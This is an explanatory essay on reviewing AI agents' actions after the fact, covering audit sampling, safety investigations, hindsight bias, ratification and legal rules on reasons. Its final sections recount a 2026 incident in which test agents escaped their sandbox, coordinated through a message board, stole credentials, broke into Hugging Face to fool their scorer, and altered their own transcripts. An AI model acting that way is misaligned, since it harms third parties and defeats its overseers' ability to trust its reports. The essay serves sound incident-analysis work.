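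Zhao leaves out materiality, sampling and auditor independence, and so does not present the verdicts as assurance opinions. An error is material if it is large enough to matter to the people who rely on the result. A single unapproved email contradicts the March claim, but an auditor working under ISAE 3000 might judge it immaterial and conclude that the firm had complied in all material respects. If an error was material but not pervasive, the auditor would give a qualified conclusion, worded as "except for". If some records were also missing, she would have to describe both problems, as the auditor of the March emails would with tx-23 and the lost hour.

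### What a sample can establish

Suppose the refund agent made 100,000 payments last year, and the auditor picks 300 at random and finds a valid approval for each. If a share p of all the payments lacked valid approval, the chance of drawing 300 payments with valid approvals is about (1 − p)³⁰⁰. This falls to 5% when p is about 1%, so she can be 95% confident that no more than about 1% of the payments, or about 1,000, lacked valid approval.

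When a sample of more than 30 contains no faults, the shortcut is to divide three by the sample size. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, recommends this for side effects that nobody in a trial experienced, and warns that finding none does not prove that none exist.

| Payments checked, all with approval | Upper limit at 95% confidence | Possible payments without approval, out of 100,000 |
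|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 3,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 1,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 100 |

A clean sample cannot support a claim about every payment, because it can easily miss rare faults. If ten of the 100,000 payments lacked approval, each would have a 99.7% chance of being left out of a sample of 300, and the chance of missing all ten would be 0.997¹⁰, or about 97%.

The calculation also assumes that every payment could have been chosen. The FRC's *ISA (UK) 530* (2025), the British standard on audit sampling, requires evidence that the population is complete. The agent's own log may be missing payments, which could then not be selected, so the auditor should draw her sample from the payment gateway's log.

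She may not need to sample approvals, because a program can compare all 100,000 payments with the approval log. She can save the sample for steps that need a person's judgement, such as deciding whether the second employee really read the file. Software faults tend to come in groups. When several faulty items share a feature, the FRC standard suggests that the auditor identify every item with that feature and extend the checks to them. If three bad refunds all followed one software update, she should check every payment the agent made from that update until the retailer corrected it.

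### The payment, the system and the cause

Auditing the whole refund system is different from reviewing the 10:05 payment. The auditor examines the system's controls as well as its output, because a system with no check on withdrawn approvals can go for months without an unauthorised payment if no manager changes her mind, and even a well-designed system can fail once. For reasonable assurance, ISAE 3000 requires her to evaluate the design of the relevant controls and to determine, by doing more than asking the staff, whether the organisation has put them into operation. If she intends to rely on a control, she also has to test whether it works.

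Aviation uses a further kind of inquiry, which aims only to prevent the next accident.

| | Review of one action | Audit of a system | Safety investigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Was the payment authorised at 10:05? | Do the controls prevent unauthorised payments? | How did the payment come about, and how can the retailer prevent another? |
| Main evidence | Records of this payment, its approval and the rule | Design documents, tests of controls, many payments | Anything that bears on the causes |
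| Result | Legitimate, illegitimate or undecidable | A conclusion with a stated level of assurance | Causes and recommendations |
| Responsibility | A separate finding | Usually with the managers who run the controls | Outside the inquiry |

Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the treaty on civil aviation, governs investigations of aircraft accidents and incidents. ICAO's *Manual of Aircraft Accident and Incident Investigation* (2015) says that these investigations do not apportion blame or liability, and that any proceedings that do must be separate. According to IFALPA's *ICAO Annex 13 at a Glance* (2026), a preliminary factual report is due within 30 days and the public final report within 12 months. *Accident Investigators Are the Guardians of Public Safety*, an article in a journal of air law, says that the no-blame rule and the investigators' independence let them review crucial evidence.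 People presumably also speak more openly if the investigator is not trying to punish them.

The engineers who built the software agent and the manager who withdrew the approval might have such a fear, though the agent does not. The retailer could use the same timeline for both inquiries, as long as it kept statements that staff made for the safety investigation out of any disciplinary case.

Ezell and colleagues adapt this tradition to AI agents and sort causes into three groups. System factors come from how developers trained and built the agent. Contextual factors come from the task, tools and information it had. Cognitive errors come from how the agent handled these. The refund case has one cause of each kind, and each suggests a different repair: the software did not recheck the approval before paying (system), the approval service sent no notice of the withdrawal (contextual), and the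 agent relied on what it had read at 10:00 (cognitive).

They divide cognitive errors further into errors of observation, understanding, decision-making and execution. If the approval service had sent a notice, the agent might have overlooked it, misread it as being about another refund, understood it and paid anyway, or tried to cancel the payment and used the wrong command. Here "cognitive" only labels visible faults and does not imply a human-like mind.

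Outsiders often cannot tell whether a system failed to recognise a command as malicious or recognised it and followed it anyway. In 2025, researchers found a flaw, EchoLeak, that let a malicious email make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, reveal confidential data. Ezell and colleagues could not determine from public information which of the two failures had occurred. They would have needed the logs, the model's reasoning and documentation of Microsoft's defences before and after the repair.

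Public incident databases rarely contain such material. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) lists three general collections that have no explicit fields for the mechanism behind an agent's failure, and proposes a registry that requires those fields. The registry's entries could help with analysis across many incidents, which *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) distinguishes from reconstructing the causes of a single incident. The same work describes incident analysis in AI safety as still at an early stage.

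These frameworks cannot replace a test of legitimacy. Ezell and colleagues use the OECD's definition of an AI incident, which requires harm. If the retailer owed the customer the 4,000 euros, the unauthorised refund may have harmed nobody. It would then count at most as a hazard, an event that could plausibly lead to an incident. An agent can also cause harm while acting within its authority.

### Who should review, and with what access?

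The people who know an agent best often have the most to lose from the review. Ezell and colleagues point out that developers have complete documentation and can examine the model directly, but may not use the best methods of causal analysis and have poor incentives to share some of their findings. An outside reviewer has less reason to be lenient but sees only what the developer or operator provides.

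ISAE 3000 partly addresses this problem. Auditors may accept an engagement only if they have no reason to expect a breach of their ethical duties, including independence, and if the team is competent in both auditing and the subject. Before using the work of the client's internal auditors, they must evaluate how objective and competent those auditors are. They must normally decline an engagement if the client restricts the work so much that they expect to reach no conclusion. But the client usually pays, and a reviewer who wants to be hired again may hesitate to call a payment undecidable. Having a regulator or court appoint the reviewer removes some of that pressure.

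Aviation investigations also involve outsiders with a stake in the result. According to Uniting Aviation's *What are the accident investigation provisions in Annex 13*, a state whose citizens were involved in an accident can be entitled to appoint an expert, who may visit the scene, see the factual information that the investigating state releases and receive the final report. When a review covers thousands of automated benefit refusals, the claimants could have a similar representative.

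How much access a reviewer needs depends on the question. To review the refund, the auditor needs the approval log, the gateway's log, the rule and the file on its adoption, but not the model. To find out whether a bank's model refused a loan because of a postcode, she needs to run the original version. For severe incidents, Ezell and colleagues recommend that investigators be able to see the code around the model, and sometimes the model's internal workings, in the version and running environment used at the time. The developer can protect secrets by giving this access on its own premises or through a restricted connection. Because prompts can contain personal data, Ezell and colleagues also suggest putting redacted logs in the incident report and giving investigators the complete ones.

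### Who bears the uncertainty when a record is missing?

Auditing standards and Zhao's method treat a lost record differently. Suppose the approval records for 6 of the 300 sampled refunds are lost, and no other evidence can replace them. Under the FRC standard, an auditor must count an item as a deviation from the control if lost documents make it impossible to test, so these six refunds give a deviation rate of 2%. Zhao would call the six refunds undecidable and report the loss as a separate fault in record-keeping.

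The FRC's rule and Zhao's verdict can both be right. The rule concerns whether the auditor can rely on the retailer's approval procedure, and she has little reason to if the procedure leaves no evidence. Zhao's verdict is about whether a particular payment broke the policy. The six lost approvals justify distrusting the procedure, but not disciplining the employees who handled those refunds.

Zhao leaves open who should bear the uncertainty and whether a missing record should ever count as a violation. Never counting it lets a company with something to hide gain by losing its logs, while always counting it gives a company whose disk failed the same verdict as one that ignored its own rules. A fairer approach is to keep the verdict at "undecidable" and let the practical consequences fall on whoever controlled the record and could reasonably have kept it. The retailer would then have to treat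 its approval procedure as unproven, and it could not demand 4,000 euros back from a customer merely because its own approval log is missing.

Robodebt did the reverse by holding missing payslips against the people who couldn't produce them. When neither a person nor an organisation has a record, the organisation was usually better able to keep it.

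## Does anything that happens after the commit count?

Events after the 10:05 refund don't change whether a grant was in force at 10:05, but they may change who owes money to whom, and they can distort the auditor's judgement. By the time the auditor finishes reviewing the refund, the retailer has lowered its limit. The warehouse may also have opened the box and found bricks, the retailer's lawyers may have thought of a better reason for paying, and the manager may have approved the refund after all.

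Evidence found after the commit counts if it shows what was true when the action was committed. If the auditor finds phone records in November showing that the manager renewed her approval at 10:04:30, the payment was already authorized when it was committed, even though the auditor didn't know it until November.

### How the outcome affects a reviewer's judgement

In *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (2003, a reprint of his 1975 paper), Fischhoff gave students a short passage about an unfamiliar event, such as the 1814 war between the British and the Gurkas of Nepal. One group estimated the chance of each of four outcomes. Four other groups read the same passage with an extra sentence that gave one of the outcomes as the real one. For three of those groups, the sentence was false.

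| Outcome of the war | Estimate by readers with no report | Estimate by readers who read that this had happened |
|---|---|---|
| British victory | 33.8% | 57.2% |
| Gurka victory | 21.3% | 38.4% |
| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32.3% | 48.0% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12.3% | 27.0% |

Fischhoff ran six such tests with four different events. In all 24 comparisons, people who were told an outcome rated it more likely than people who were not, by 10.8 percentage points on average. The report also changed which evidence seemed important. One fact in the British case was that officers had learned caution only after sharp reverses. Students in one group told of a British victory rated its relevance at 5.78 out of 7 on average, while students given no report rated it at 4.28. An auditor who knows about the bricks may likewise see a warning in a warehouse note that nobody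 would have remarked on at 10:05.

Asking people to disregard the outcome hardly helped. When Fischhoff told 80 students to answer as if they did not know the outcome, their estimates were still 9.2 points too high on average. He concedes that part of the increase could be reasonable, because people can learn something from an outcome about the situation that produced it.

Later attempts to repeat these results have had mixed success. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a database of replications, lists one success and two failures. In the successful one, Chen and colleagues (2021) tested 890 people and found an average effect of 0.60 standard deviations. Seda and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias*, found no significant difference among 431 Brazilians, and an effect of only 0.12 standard deviations when they pooled all their comparisons. Both teams repeated the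 experiment in which people try to ignore the outcome, so it remains uncertain how badly people do at that.

Kneer and Skoczeń's *Outcome effects, moral luck and the hindsight bias* tests judgments closer to those a reviewer makes. In ten preregistered experiments with 2,043 participants, a harmful outcome led people to judge that harm had been more probable and therefore to find more negligence.

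An outcome can also affect a judgement even when everyone knows the odds. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, described a man with chest pain whose physician decided on a bypass operation. The operation would relieve the pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but 8% of patients die from it. Twenty students rated this and similar decisions from −3 (inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). On average they gave the physician 0.85 when the man survived and −0.05 when he died, although the decision was the same. Seven of the eight students the researchers asked thought outcomes should not count, but they showed the bias too.

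The result was the same for gambles. In one example, a man takes a guaranteed $200 instead of an 80% chance of $300. People rated his choice 15.1 on a scale from −30 to 30 if the gamble would have lost, and 9.3 if it would have won.

This effect has held up better. In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023), Aiyer, Kam and colleagues repeated the bypass case with 692 people, each of whom saw only one outcome. The effect was between 0.77 and 1.1 standard deviations, and still 0.64 among participants who believed outcomes should not matter.

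Baron and Hershey accept outcomes only as evidence of what the decision-maker knew. If the retailer kept no record of what the second employee saw in the file, the bricks are weak evidence that she did not look carefully. They add no evidence if the auditor has everything she had.

Most of the five tests leave little room for these biases because they check plain facts, such as whether a grant covered 4,000 euros. The danger is greater when a rule uses words such as "reasonable" or "adequate", for example by requiring an adequate check of the file. Instructions to disregard the outcome may not work, so the retailer would do better to have someone who has not heard about the bricks judge whether the check was adequate.

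### Rules that fix the reviewer's viewpoint

Courts have rules against hindsight. In *Graham v. Connor* (1989), the Supreme Court held that judges must assess an officer's use of force from the viewpoint of a reasonable officer on the scene. A diabetic man had hurried into a shop for orange juice, seen the queue and hurried out. A police officer became suspicious and stopped the car he was travelling in. Other officers handcuffed the man and threw him into a police car, and he suffered a broken foot.

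On this test, the later news that the man had done nothing wrong in the shop cannot make the force unreasonable, because a viewpoint rule excludes what people learned afterwards. The rule does allow what his friend told the first officer about the "sugar reaction", because the officer heard it before anyone used handcuffs.

Company directors in the United States have a similar protection, the business judgment rule. Courts presume that directors acted in good faith and with proper information, and do not hold them liable merely because a decision lost money.

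The objection is that such rules can reward ignorance, because someone who never investigates is judged on fewer facts. Chang (2022), in *Who Is the Reasonable Police Officer?*, reports the related criticism that the *Graham* test is vague and defers too much to the police. Courts have partly answered the objection by limiting the business judgment rule to directors who informed themselves. In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), the Delaware Supreme Court found directors grossly negligent because they had approved the sale of their company at a two-hour meeting without any study of its value.

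The US Supreme Court's *Barnes v. Felix* (2025) deals with how far back a judge may look. An officer jumped onto the doorsill of a car as it began to move. Two seconds later he fired the first of two shots, which killed the driver. The lower courts considered only those two seconds, when the officer was clinging to a moving car and in obvious danger. All nine justices rejected that approach and required courts to also consider the events leading up to the shooting. They did not decide how much it matters if the officer created the danger himself.

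The authority test depends on whether the agent actually had permission, unlike viewpoint rules, which depend on what somebody knew. The refund agent's payment was reasonable given its information, but it was still unauthorised. If authority depended on what an agent knew, an agent could keep its authority by never checking whether it had lost permission.

What the agent knew is relevant to blame. But whether it was careless to let the agent pay without rechecking depends on what the retailer knew when it set the agent up, which may have been months before the refund.

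### Can a better reason replace the original one?

American courts judge a public body's decision by the reasons the body relied on at the time. The rule comes from *SEC v. Chenery Corp.* (1943). A company's managers had bought shares in it during its reorganisation, and the Securities and Exchange Commission refused to let them exchange those shares on the same terms as other shareholders. The commission based its refusal on earlier court decisions about the duties of people in positions of trust, but the Supreme Court found that those decisions did not justify the refusal. The commission's lawyers also defended the refusal by citing its experience with reorganisations, but the court would not consider this because the commission had not relied on it when making the decision.

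The commission reconsidered the case and reached the same result, this time giving its own experience as the reason. The Supreme Court upheld that decision in 1947. So a public body can act on a new reason only by making a new decision.

*Department of Homeland Security v. Regents of the University of California* (2020) shows how strict this can be. In 2017 the department ended DACA, a programme that protected people from deportation if they had come to the United States as children. Its stated reason was that the programme was unlawful. A court found the explanation inadequate and gave the department time to improve it. A new secretary then wrote a memorandum that defended the 2017 decision and added policy reasons. The Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that she could have made a new decision for those reasons, but because she had chosen to defend the old one, she could only elaborate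 on its original reasons. Chief Justice Roberts warned that courts and opponents would otherwise have to respond to reasons that kept changing. Justice Kavanaugh thought the rule should exclude only arguments that lawyers invent for a lawsuit, not an explanation from the head of the department.

English courts are slightly more willing to consider later explanations. In *R v Westminster City Council, ex parte Ermakov* (1996), a man asked the council for housing after his family had left Greece, where he said relatives had harassed them. The council turned him down and wrote that it could not confirm the harassment. In court, an official gave a different reason, that the family could reasonably have stayed even if the harassment had happened. The Court of Appeal rejected the new reason. It held that later evidence may explain the reasons in a decision letter, and in exceptional cases correct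 or add to them, but should not generally contradict or replace them.

These rules bind public bodies, not retailers, but an auditor can use the same distinction in any review. An official who explains what an abbreviation in the file means is interpreting the original decision, while one who offers a ground that the file contradicts is defending a different decision from the one that was made.

### What counts as the reason when a model decided?

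Several things might count as a model's reason: the instructions it received, the text it produced, the calculation inside it, and the thinking of the official who signed the decision. The text is the easiest to find, but it may not describe what produced the result.

The US District Court for the Southern District of New York dealt with such texts in *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities* (2026). In April 2025 the National Endowment for the Humanities, a federal agency, cancelled more than 1,400 grants worth over $100 million. Staff of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) had used ChatGPT to find projects connected with diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI). According to Techdirt (2026), they asked it whether a project related "at all to DEI" and limited the answer to 120 characters. Fox, a staff member, testified that he had not defined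 DEI for ChatGPT and had no idea how it understood the term.

Judge Colleen McMahon refused to treat ChatGPT as separate from the government, calling it "the Government's chosen instrument" in a passage quoted by The Verge Today's *Doge chatgpt grants canceled* (2026). She also found no evidence that Fox or his colleague had meaningfully reviewed whether ChatGPT's rationales made sense.

The judge did not have to work out what had happened inside the model, because the government had acted on the short texts and that made them its reasons. It could not disown them on the ground that a machine had written them. If other courts follow her, an official who adopts a model's rationale without reading it will still be bound by it.

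The ruling also concerned who had made the decision. Free Speech Center's *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities* (2026) reports that the agency's acting chair had cancelled the grants based on information from subordinates, but according to SDNY Blog, the judge found that DOGE officials had "exercised decisive authority" over the choice. CBS News gives three grounds for the ruling: violations of free speech and equal protection, and the lack of any statutory authority. Careful, well-argued rationales would not have fixed the lack of authority. The case is therefore of little help in judging a decision that the right official makes with a model's help.

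It also leaves open what happens when a system refuses a benefit automatically and stores only a score. The *Ermakov* rule suggests that the agency could use the score, the threshold and the policy version to explain a terse letter, because all three existed when it refused the claim. If the agency later asks a language model to write out why the claim failed, the result is a new reason, even if every sentence in it is plausible.

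### When somebody approves the act afterwards

The law of agency, which governs people who act on behalf of others, lets the person represented ratify an unauthorised act. The law then generally treats the act as if it had been authorised from the start. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), an influential summary of American law, attaches conditions:

- The actor must have acted, or claimed to act, on that person's behalf.
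- The person must know the important facts, or the ratification does not bind them.
- They must accept the whole transaction and not only the favourable parts.
- They must ratify before it would be unfair to others.

The person ratifying an action must also still have the power to approve it at that time. In *Federal Election Commission v. NRA Political Victory Fund* (1994), the commission had asked the Supreme Court to hear a case, although only the Solicitor General could authorise that request. He approved it after the filing deadline had passed. The court held that the approval was too late, because he could no longer have filed the request himself.

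The same principle applies to the refund. The manager could approve 4,000 euros at 10:05, when her limit was 5,000. By 11:00, her limit has been 3,000 for half an hour, so if she changes her mind then, someone more senior will probably have to ratify the payment, unless the new rule makes an exception for older cases.

Legal systems differ on how far a ratification may affect third parties. In the English case *Bolton Partners v Lambert* (1889), Lambert made an offer for a company's property and a director accepted it without authority. Lambert withdrew the offer before the company ratified the acceptance, but the court held him to the contract. Under the *Restatement* he would have been free, because the other party may withdraw until ratification. The English result lets one side wait to decide whether it wants the contract while the other cannot withdraw.

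Ratification cannot make an action legitimate if nobody could have authorized it beforehand. No minister could have made a Robodebt demand lawful by approving it later, because the Social Security Act gave no one the power to issue it.

These rules need some adjustment for software because the *Restatement* treats a computer program as a tool of the person who uses it, so the refund agent is not an agent in the legal sense. The retailer can still decide to stand by the payment, and a court would probably care more about that decision than about what it is called.

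*Mandato*, the proposed control system for AI agents, records ratification in its log. Racioppi models its permissions on the Italian contract of mandate, under which one person acts for another. Each permission is a signed file that names the person who grants it, the agent, the tools the agent may use, the limits and the period covered. A later approval adds another signed record to the end of the log without changing the earlier entries. For the refund, the log would show the withdrawal at 10:04, the payment at 10:05 and the ratification at the time it was given.

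The design is an imperfect fit for the refund. Its provision for ratification covers actions that the system denied or passed to a person for confirmation. Such actions have normally not taken effect, so approving one is closer to permitting a new attempt. The 10:05 payment is different. *Mandato* checks a list of withdrawn permissions that may be out of date by up to a set limit. A payment made during that delay would appear in the log as permitted, so someone would first have to notice that it needed ratifying.

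Racioppi also lists records of ratification among the ways to meet the AI Act's requirement of human oversight. These records are weak evidence of oversight, because a manager who approves a payment an hour after it was made could not have stopped it. If a log contains many ratifications, the auditor should ask whether anyone still waits for approval before acting.

### When the rule changes or turns out to be invalid

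A new rule normally applies only from its own date. In *Landgraf v. USI Film Products* (1994), the Supreme Court explained that, unless Congress has clearly provided otherwise, courts presume a new statute does not take away rights that people had when they acted, add to their liability for past conduct, or attach new duties to completed transactions. The British Interpretation Act 1978 similarly preserves what people duly did under a law before its repeal. People would struggle to plan if a payment that was lawful when they made it in March could become unlawful in May.

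Legislatures can override this presumption. In February 2013 the English Court of Appeal found that the government had cut jobseekers' benefits under invalid regulations. The next month Parliament passed an act that treated the regulations as valid from the beginning. The courts later held that the act violated the fair-trial rights of people who had already challenged their penalties, but it stayed in force. An auditor of those penalties would have to report both that they had no legal basis when officials imposed them and that Parliament supplied one afterwards.

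A finding that a rule was invalid usually applies to actions taken before it, because the court is deciding that the rule never had legal force, rather than changing it. For example, ACLS's *Federal Judge Rules to Restore National Endowment of the Arts Funding* (2026) quotes the ruling that the terminations of the humanities grants were "without legal effect".

A court can also correct the interpretation of a valid law, and the correction applies to past actions too. In England, a prison governor worked out Michelle Evans's release date from a two-year sentence using a method the courts had approved. A court then decided the method was wrong and she should have been released 59 days earlier. In *R v Governor of Brockhill Prison, ex parte Evans (No 2)* (2000), the House of Lords upheld her damages for false imprisonment. The governor had followed the law as the courts understood it at the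 time, and anyone who repeated his calculation would have got the same date.

Undoing everything that rested on an invalid rule can cause serious harm, so the law limits how much is undone. Since 2022, English courts have been able to delay an order that sets a decision aside, or to restrict its effect on the past. The EU's Court of Justice can preserve some effects of an act that it annuls. A person who misses the deadline for a challenge may also remain bound by an invalid decision. A reviewer should therefore state separately whether a decision was invalid and whether any court has set it aside.

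### Excusing, repairing and legitimising

The Evans case shows the difference between excusing an action, repairing its harm and making it lawful, which people often confuse. The governor had an excuse, since he could not have known that the courts would change their minds, and the damages repaired some of the harm, but the extra 59 days were still unlawful.

Excusing an action reduces the blame on a person or organisation. Repairing it changes its consequences, by returning money, paying compensation or ratifying a transaction so that both sides can rely on it. Only evidence about 10:05 can legitimise the refund, by showing that it passed all five tests at that moment.

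| What the auditor learns | What it changes | Did the payment have authority at 10:05? |
|---|---|---|
| The agent had no means of learning about the withdrawal | It moves the blame to whoever designed the process | No |
| The retailer owed the customer the money | The retailer lost nothing and has little ground to reclaim it | No |
| A senior manager ratified the payment the next day | The customer can safely keep the money | No, although the law may treat it as authorised |
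| The manager had renewed her approval by phone at 10:04:30 | It corrects the auditor's provisional result | Yes, if the rules allow approval by phone |

Even if the ratified payment is now in order, marking it simply as "approved" hides the fact that the retailer's agent pays without checking whether an approval has been withdrawn. The next manager who withdraws an approval may not want to ratify the payment afterwards.

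## What did investigations of the 2026 AI agent incidents establish?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company whose platform developers use to share models and datasets. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR, a research organisation, has documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results. The Hugging Face break-in is a good test of retrospective review because several parties examined it using different records, and two long reports on it were both published on 26 August.

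The agents were working on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent has to use a known security flaw in a program to retrieve a secret string, called the flag. OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that normally block such work to measure what its models could do. The agents were supposed to be cut off from the internet and from one another, but they could all reach Artifactory, an internal service that supplied them with software packages. They found ways to exchange messages through it and to get onto the internet. There they collected login credentials that people had accidentally exposed, and between 11 and 13 July they took over parts of Hugging Face's production systems and copied private data and code.

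### Who investigated, and with which records?

Hugging Face investigated first, reconstructing more than 17,000 recorded events. It concluded that an autonomous agent system was responsible for the breach but did not know which model powered it, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). OpenAI then investigated its agents and systems, and hired advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to validate key findings. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reported the outside review in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work for METR and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations.

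| Investigator | Main records | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Traces of the intrusion in its own systems | It could not see who ran the agents |
| OpenAI | Agents' transcripts, security alerts, network logs, and files the agents had stored elsewhere | It was investigating itself |
| METR and Redwood | About 1,300 transcripts with the agents' reasoning, and 1.2 million entries from the message board | OpenAI supplied the records, and the main model was unavailable |

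Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI over three visits and questioned nine of its researchers in some depth. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. They did not see OpenAI's report before it came out and did not check its claims. OpenAI drew on their findings for its own report, so agreement between the two reports is not always independent confirmation.

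### How the companies connected the break-in to OpenAI

| Date in July | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 | Agents first extract internal data from Hugging Face |
| 13 | Hugging Face cuts off their access |
| 16 | Hugging Face discloses the break-in |
| 17 | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to find out whether its own data was affected |
| 19 | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI to unusual activity in its research systems, and OpenAI starts stopping the tests |
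| 20 | OpenAI finds Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and informs Hugging Face |
| 21 | OpenAI discloses its agents' role |

On 17 July, OpenAI was still asking about the Hugging Face break-in as a possible victim itself. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, Hugging Face had by then reported the intrusion to law enforcement without knowing who was behind it.

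OpenAI describes three matches between the two companies' evidence. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials that OpenAI found among the agents' files. Hugging Face also found the address of OpenAI's package service and the outside storage account where the agents had been keeping files. The matching credentials alone were weak evidence, because two intruders can steal the same password, and OpenAI concluded from them only that the two companies might be investigating the same incident. An unrelated intruder would be much less likely to have also used OpenAI's package service and the same storage account.

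The agents' transcripts then showed the individual actions. The two August reports agree closely on the main steps. OpenAI puts the first command that an agent ran on a Hugging Face server at 16:07 UTC on 11 July, and Wijk and colleagues put it at around 16:00. The reports differ more on how many Hugging Face credentials an agent found the day before. Wijk and colleagues describe two working credentials, found at about 09:40, while OpenAI counts 14 at 09:41. Neither report explains the difference, but it doesn't affect who was responsible.

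### Where the figures of 1,200 and 700 come from

Wijk and colleagues report that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the main message board, and that about 700 of these agents joined the attack. The two agent counts come from different methods and are not equally reliable.

To find the agents that had used the board, OpenAI searched the transcripts of its ExploitGym runs from 7 to 13 July for the board's location in the package service. The search returned 1,196 transcripts, 1,074 from an internal research model and 122 from GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also sells. The figure of 1,200 is therefore close to a simple count of transcripts, which someone with the same files could repeat.

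The figure of 700 depends on the judgement of a language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which read all the transcripts and flagged agents that attacked Hugging Face or did something clearly useful to the attack, such as searching the internet for exposed credentials. Some of the 700 may therefore never have touched Hugging Face's systems. The researchers also followed 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack. Over 90% of them joined in, though some perhaps only briefly.

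The number of messages is also approximate. One table in the report gives 63,363 messages, excluding files, for the week of the attack. Another table's categories, which aren't supposed to overlap, add up to 70,288. The discrepancy matters little because both counts come to roughly 70,000 with files included, but it is a reason not to quote the figures more precisely.

A bigger question is whether the researchers had all the relevant transcripts. For their first two visits, OpenAI gave them about 285, which it had chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. To test this set, the researchers drew 100 random messages from the board and looked for the agents that had written them. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack, and the researchers could find the agents for only three of those. OpenAI searched harder and found the agents for six, but when it repeated the test with about 300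 messages, it could trace only a quarter. It then invited the researchers back and gave them the 1,196 transcripts.

In a new sample of 100 messages, the investigators traced 99 to agents in the larger set, and they concluded that these agents wrote "well over 95%" of the relevant messages. With one untraced message in 100, the 95% upper confidence limit for the untraced share is about 4.7%, so the sample supports "over 95%" but hardly "well over". The test also covered only the main board, and the agents sometimes communicated elsewhere.

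This comparison of two records exposes omissions, although OpenAI supplied both. It changed the findings as well as the figures, because the researchers learned only on their third visit that agents had falsified parts of their own transcripts.

### Were the agents after the answers or the scorer?

In July, Fortune (2026) reported that the agents had been looking in Hugging Face's datasets for answers that would let them pass the test. OpenAI's August report similarly describes the attack as an attempt to find or steal solutions. Wijk and colleagues disagree. They think the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it.

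Wijk and colleagues' best argument is that by 9 July, agents on the board had already worked out how to compute the flag for any task. But the agents had also read the ExploitGym paper and inferred that a scorer would read their transcripts and reject any flag obtained in the wrong way. As far as Wijk and colleagues could establish, OpenAI was not running such a check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the computed flag. Instead, they broke into another company, partly to get around the check they expected.

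The researchers also had a language model classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several reasons.

| Reason found in the agent's reasoning | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other attempts at the tasks | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Exploring whatever turned up | 44 |
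| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program under attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The model classified the scorer as the main reason for about 60% of the agents, and solutions or records of other attempts as the main reason for about 30%. OpenAI's explanation therefore fits some of the agents. The two explanations overlap, since a record of another attempt might contain both a solution and clues about the scoring. Hiding the solutions would do little to stop an agent that already has the answer and is looking for a way to get it accepted.

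These percentages are rough. Wijk and colleagues had no time to check the classifications carefully, and they did most of their analysis with GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. They found that its analysis often reflected the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to Hugging Face's code with a harmless-looking description. The first reviewing model did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second suggested this was less worrying because other agents had approved the change.

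There is better evidence about what triggered the agents' behaviour. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks in its version of the benchmark. These made up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Agents with an apparently impossible task were far more likely to look for another way to pass. OpenAI also reports that during one of the training runs behind the main model, agents probed systems outside their tasks increasingly often and were sometimes rewarded for it. The outside researchers were not allowed to investigate how training had produced the behaviour, so OpenAI is the only source for these claims about training.

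### Transcripts that the agents had altered

Wijk and colleagues found at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, in which an agent had replaced the real result of a command with a false one. In one, a command that should have printed "REAL" appears to have printed "SPOOFTEST". The cases they found were all small, obvious tests, and the preparations for them were visible in the transcripts. The agents did not alter their written reasoning, which often described what they were doing. Wijk and colleagues could not rule out having missed subtler changes.

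OpenAI states that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. This is compatible with what Wijk and colleagues report only if those logs differ from the transcripts they received. They guess that a scorer would have used transcripts like theirs, in which case OpenAI's statement would be wrong. Neither report establishes whether the logs and transcripts differed.

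There is a similar doubt about the message board. Agents had gained administrator rights over the system that stored it by 19 July, and OpenAI copied it on 20 July. The researchers saw agents try to delete messages and fail, but they had no transcripts from 19 July, so they could not rule out later changes.

The transcripts also lacked times for individual actions. The researchers estimated them from moments when an agent saw the time, for example in a reply from a website, and spaced the actions in between evenly. To test the method, they hid about 139,000 known times one by one and estimated each from its neighbours. The median error was 12 seconds, and 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes, but the worst was off by about nine hours. The estimates are accurate enough to put the main events in order, but not to determine which of two agents acted first within the same minute.

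The two reports disagree about when the agents posted their first message, and accurate clocks would not resolve this. OpenAI dates the first message on the rebuilt package service to 16:01 on 8 July, while Wijk and colleagues date the first message on the main board to about 23:00. The agents wrote their messages as folder names. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agent that started the board discovered that it could create folders, and about seven hours later it used one to ask for help. The record is the same, but OpenAI probably counted the first folder and the researchers the first request.

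### The break-in fails on authority

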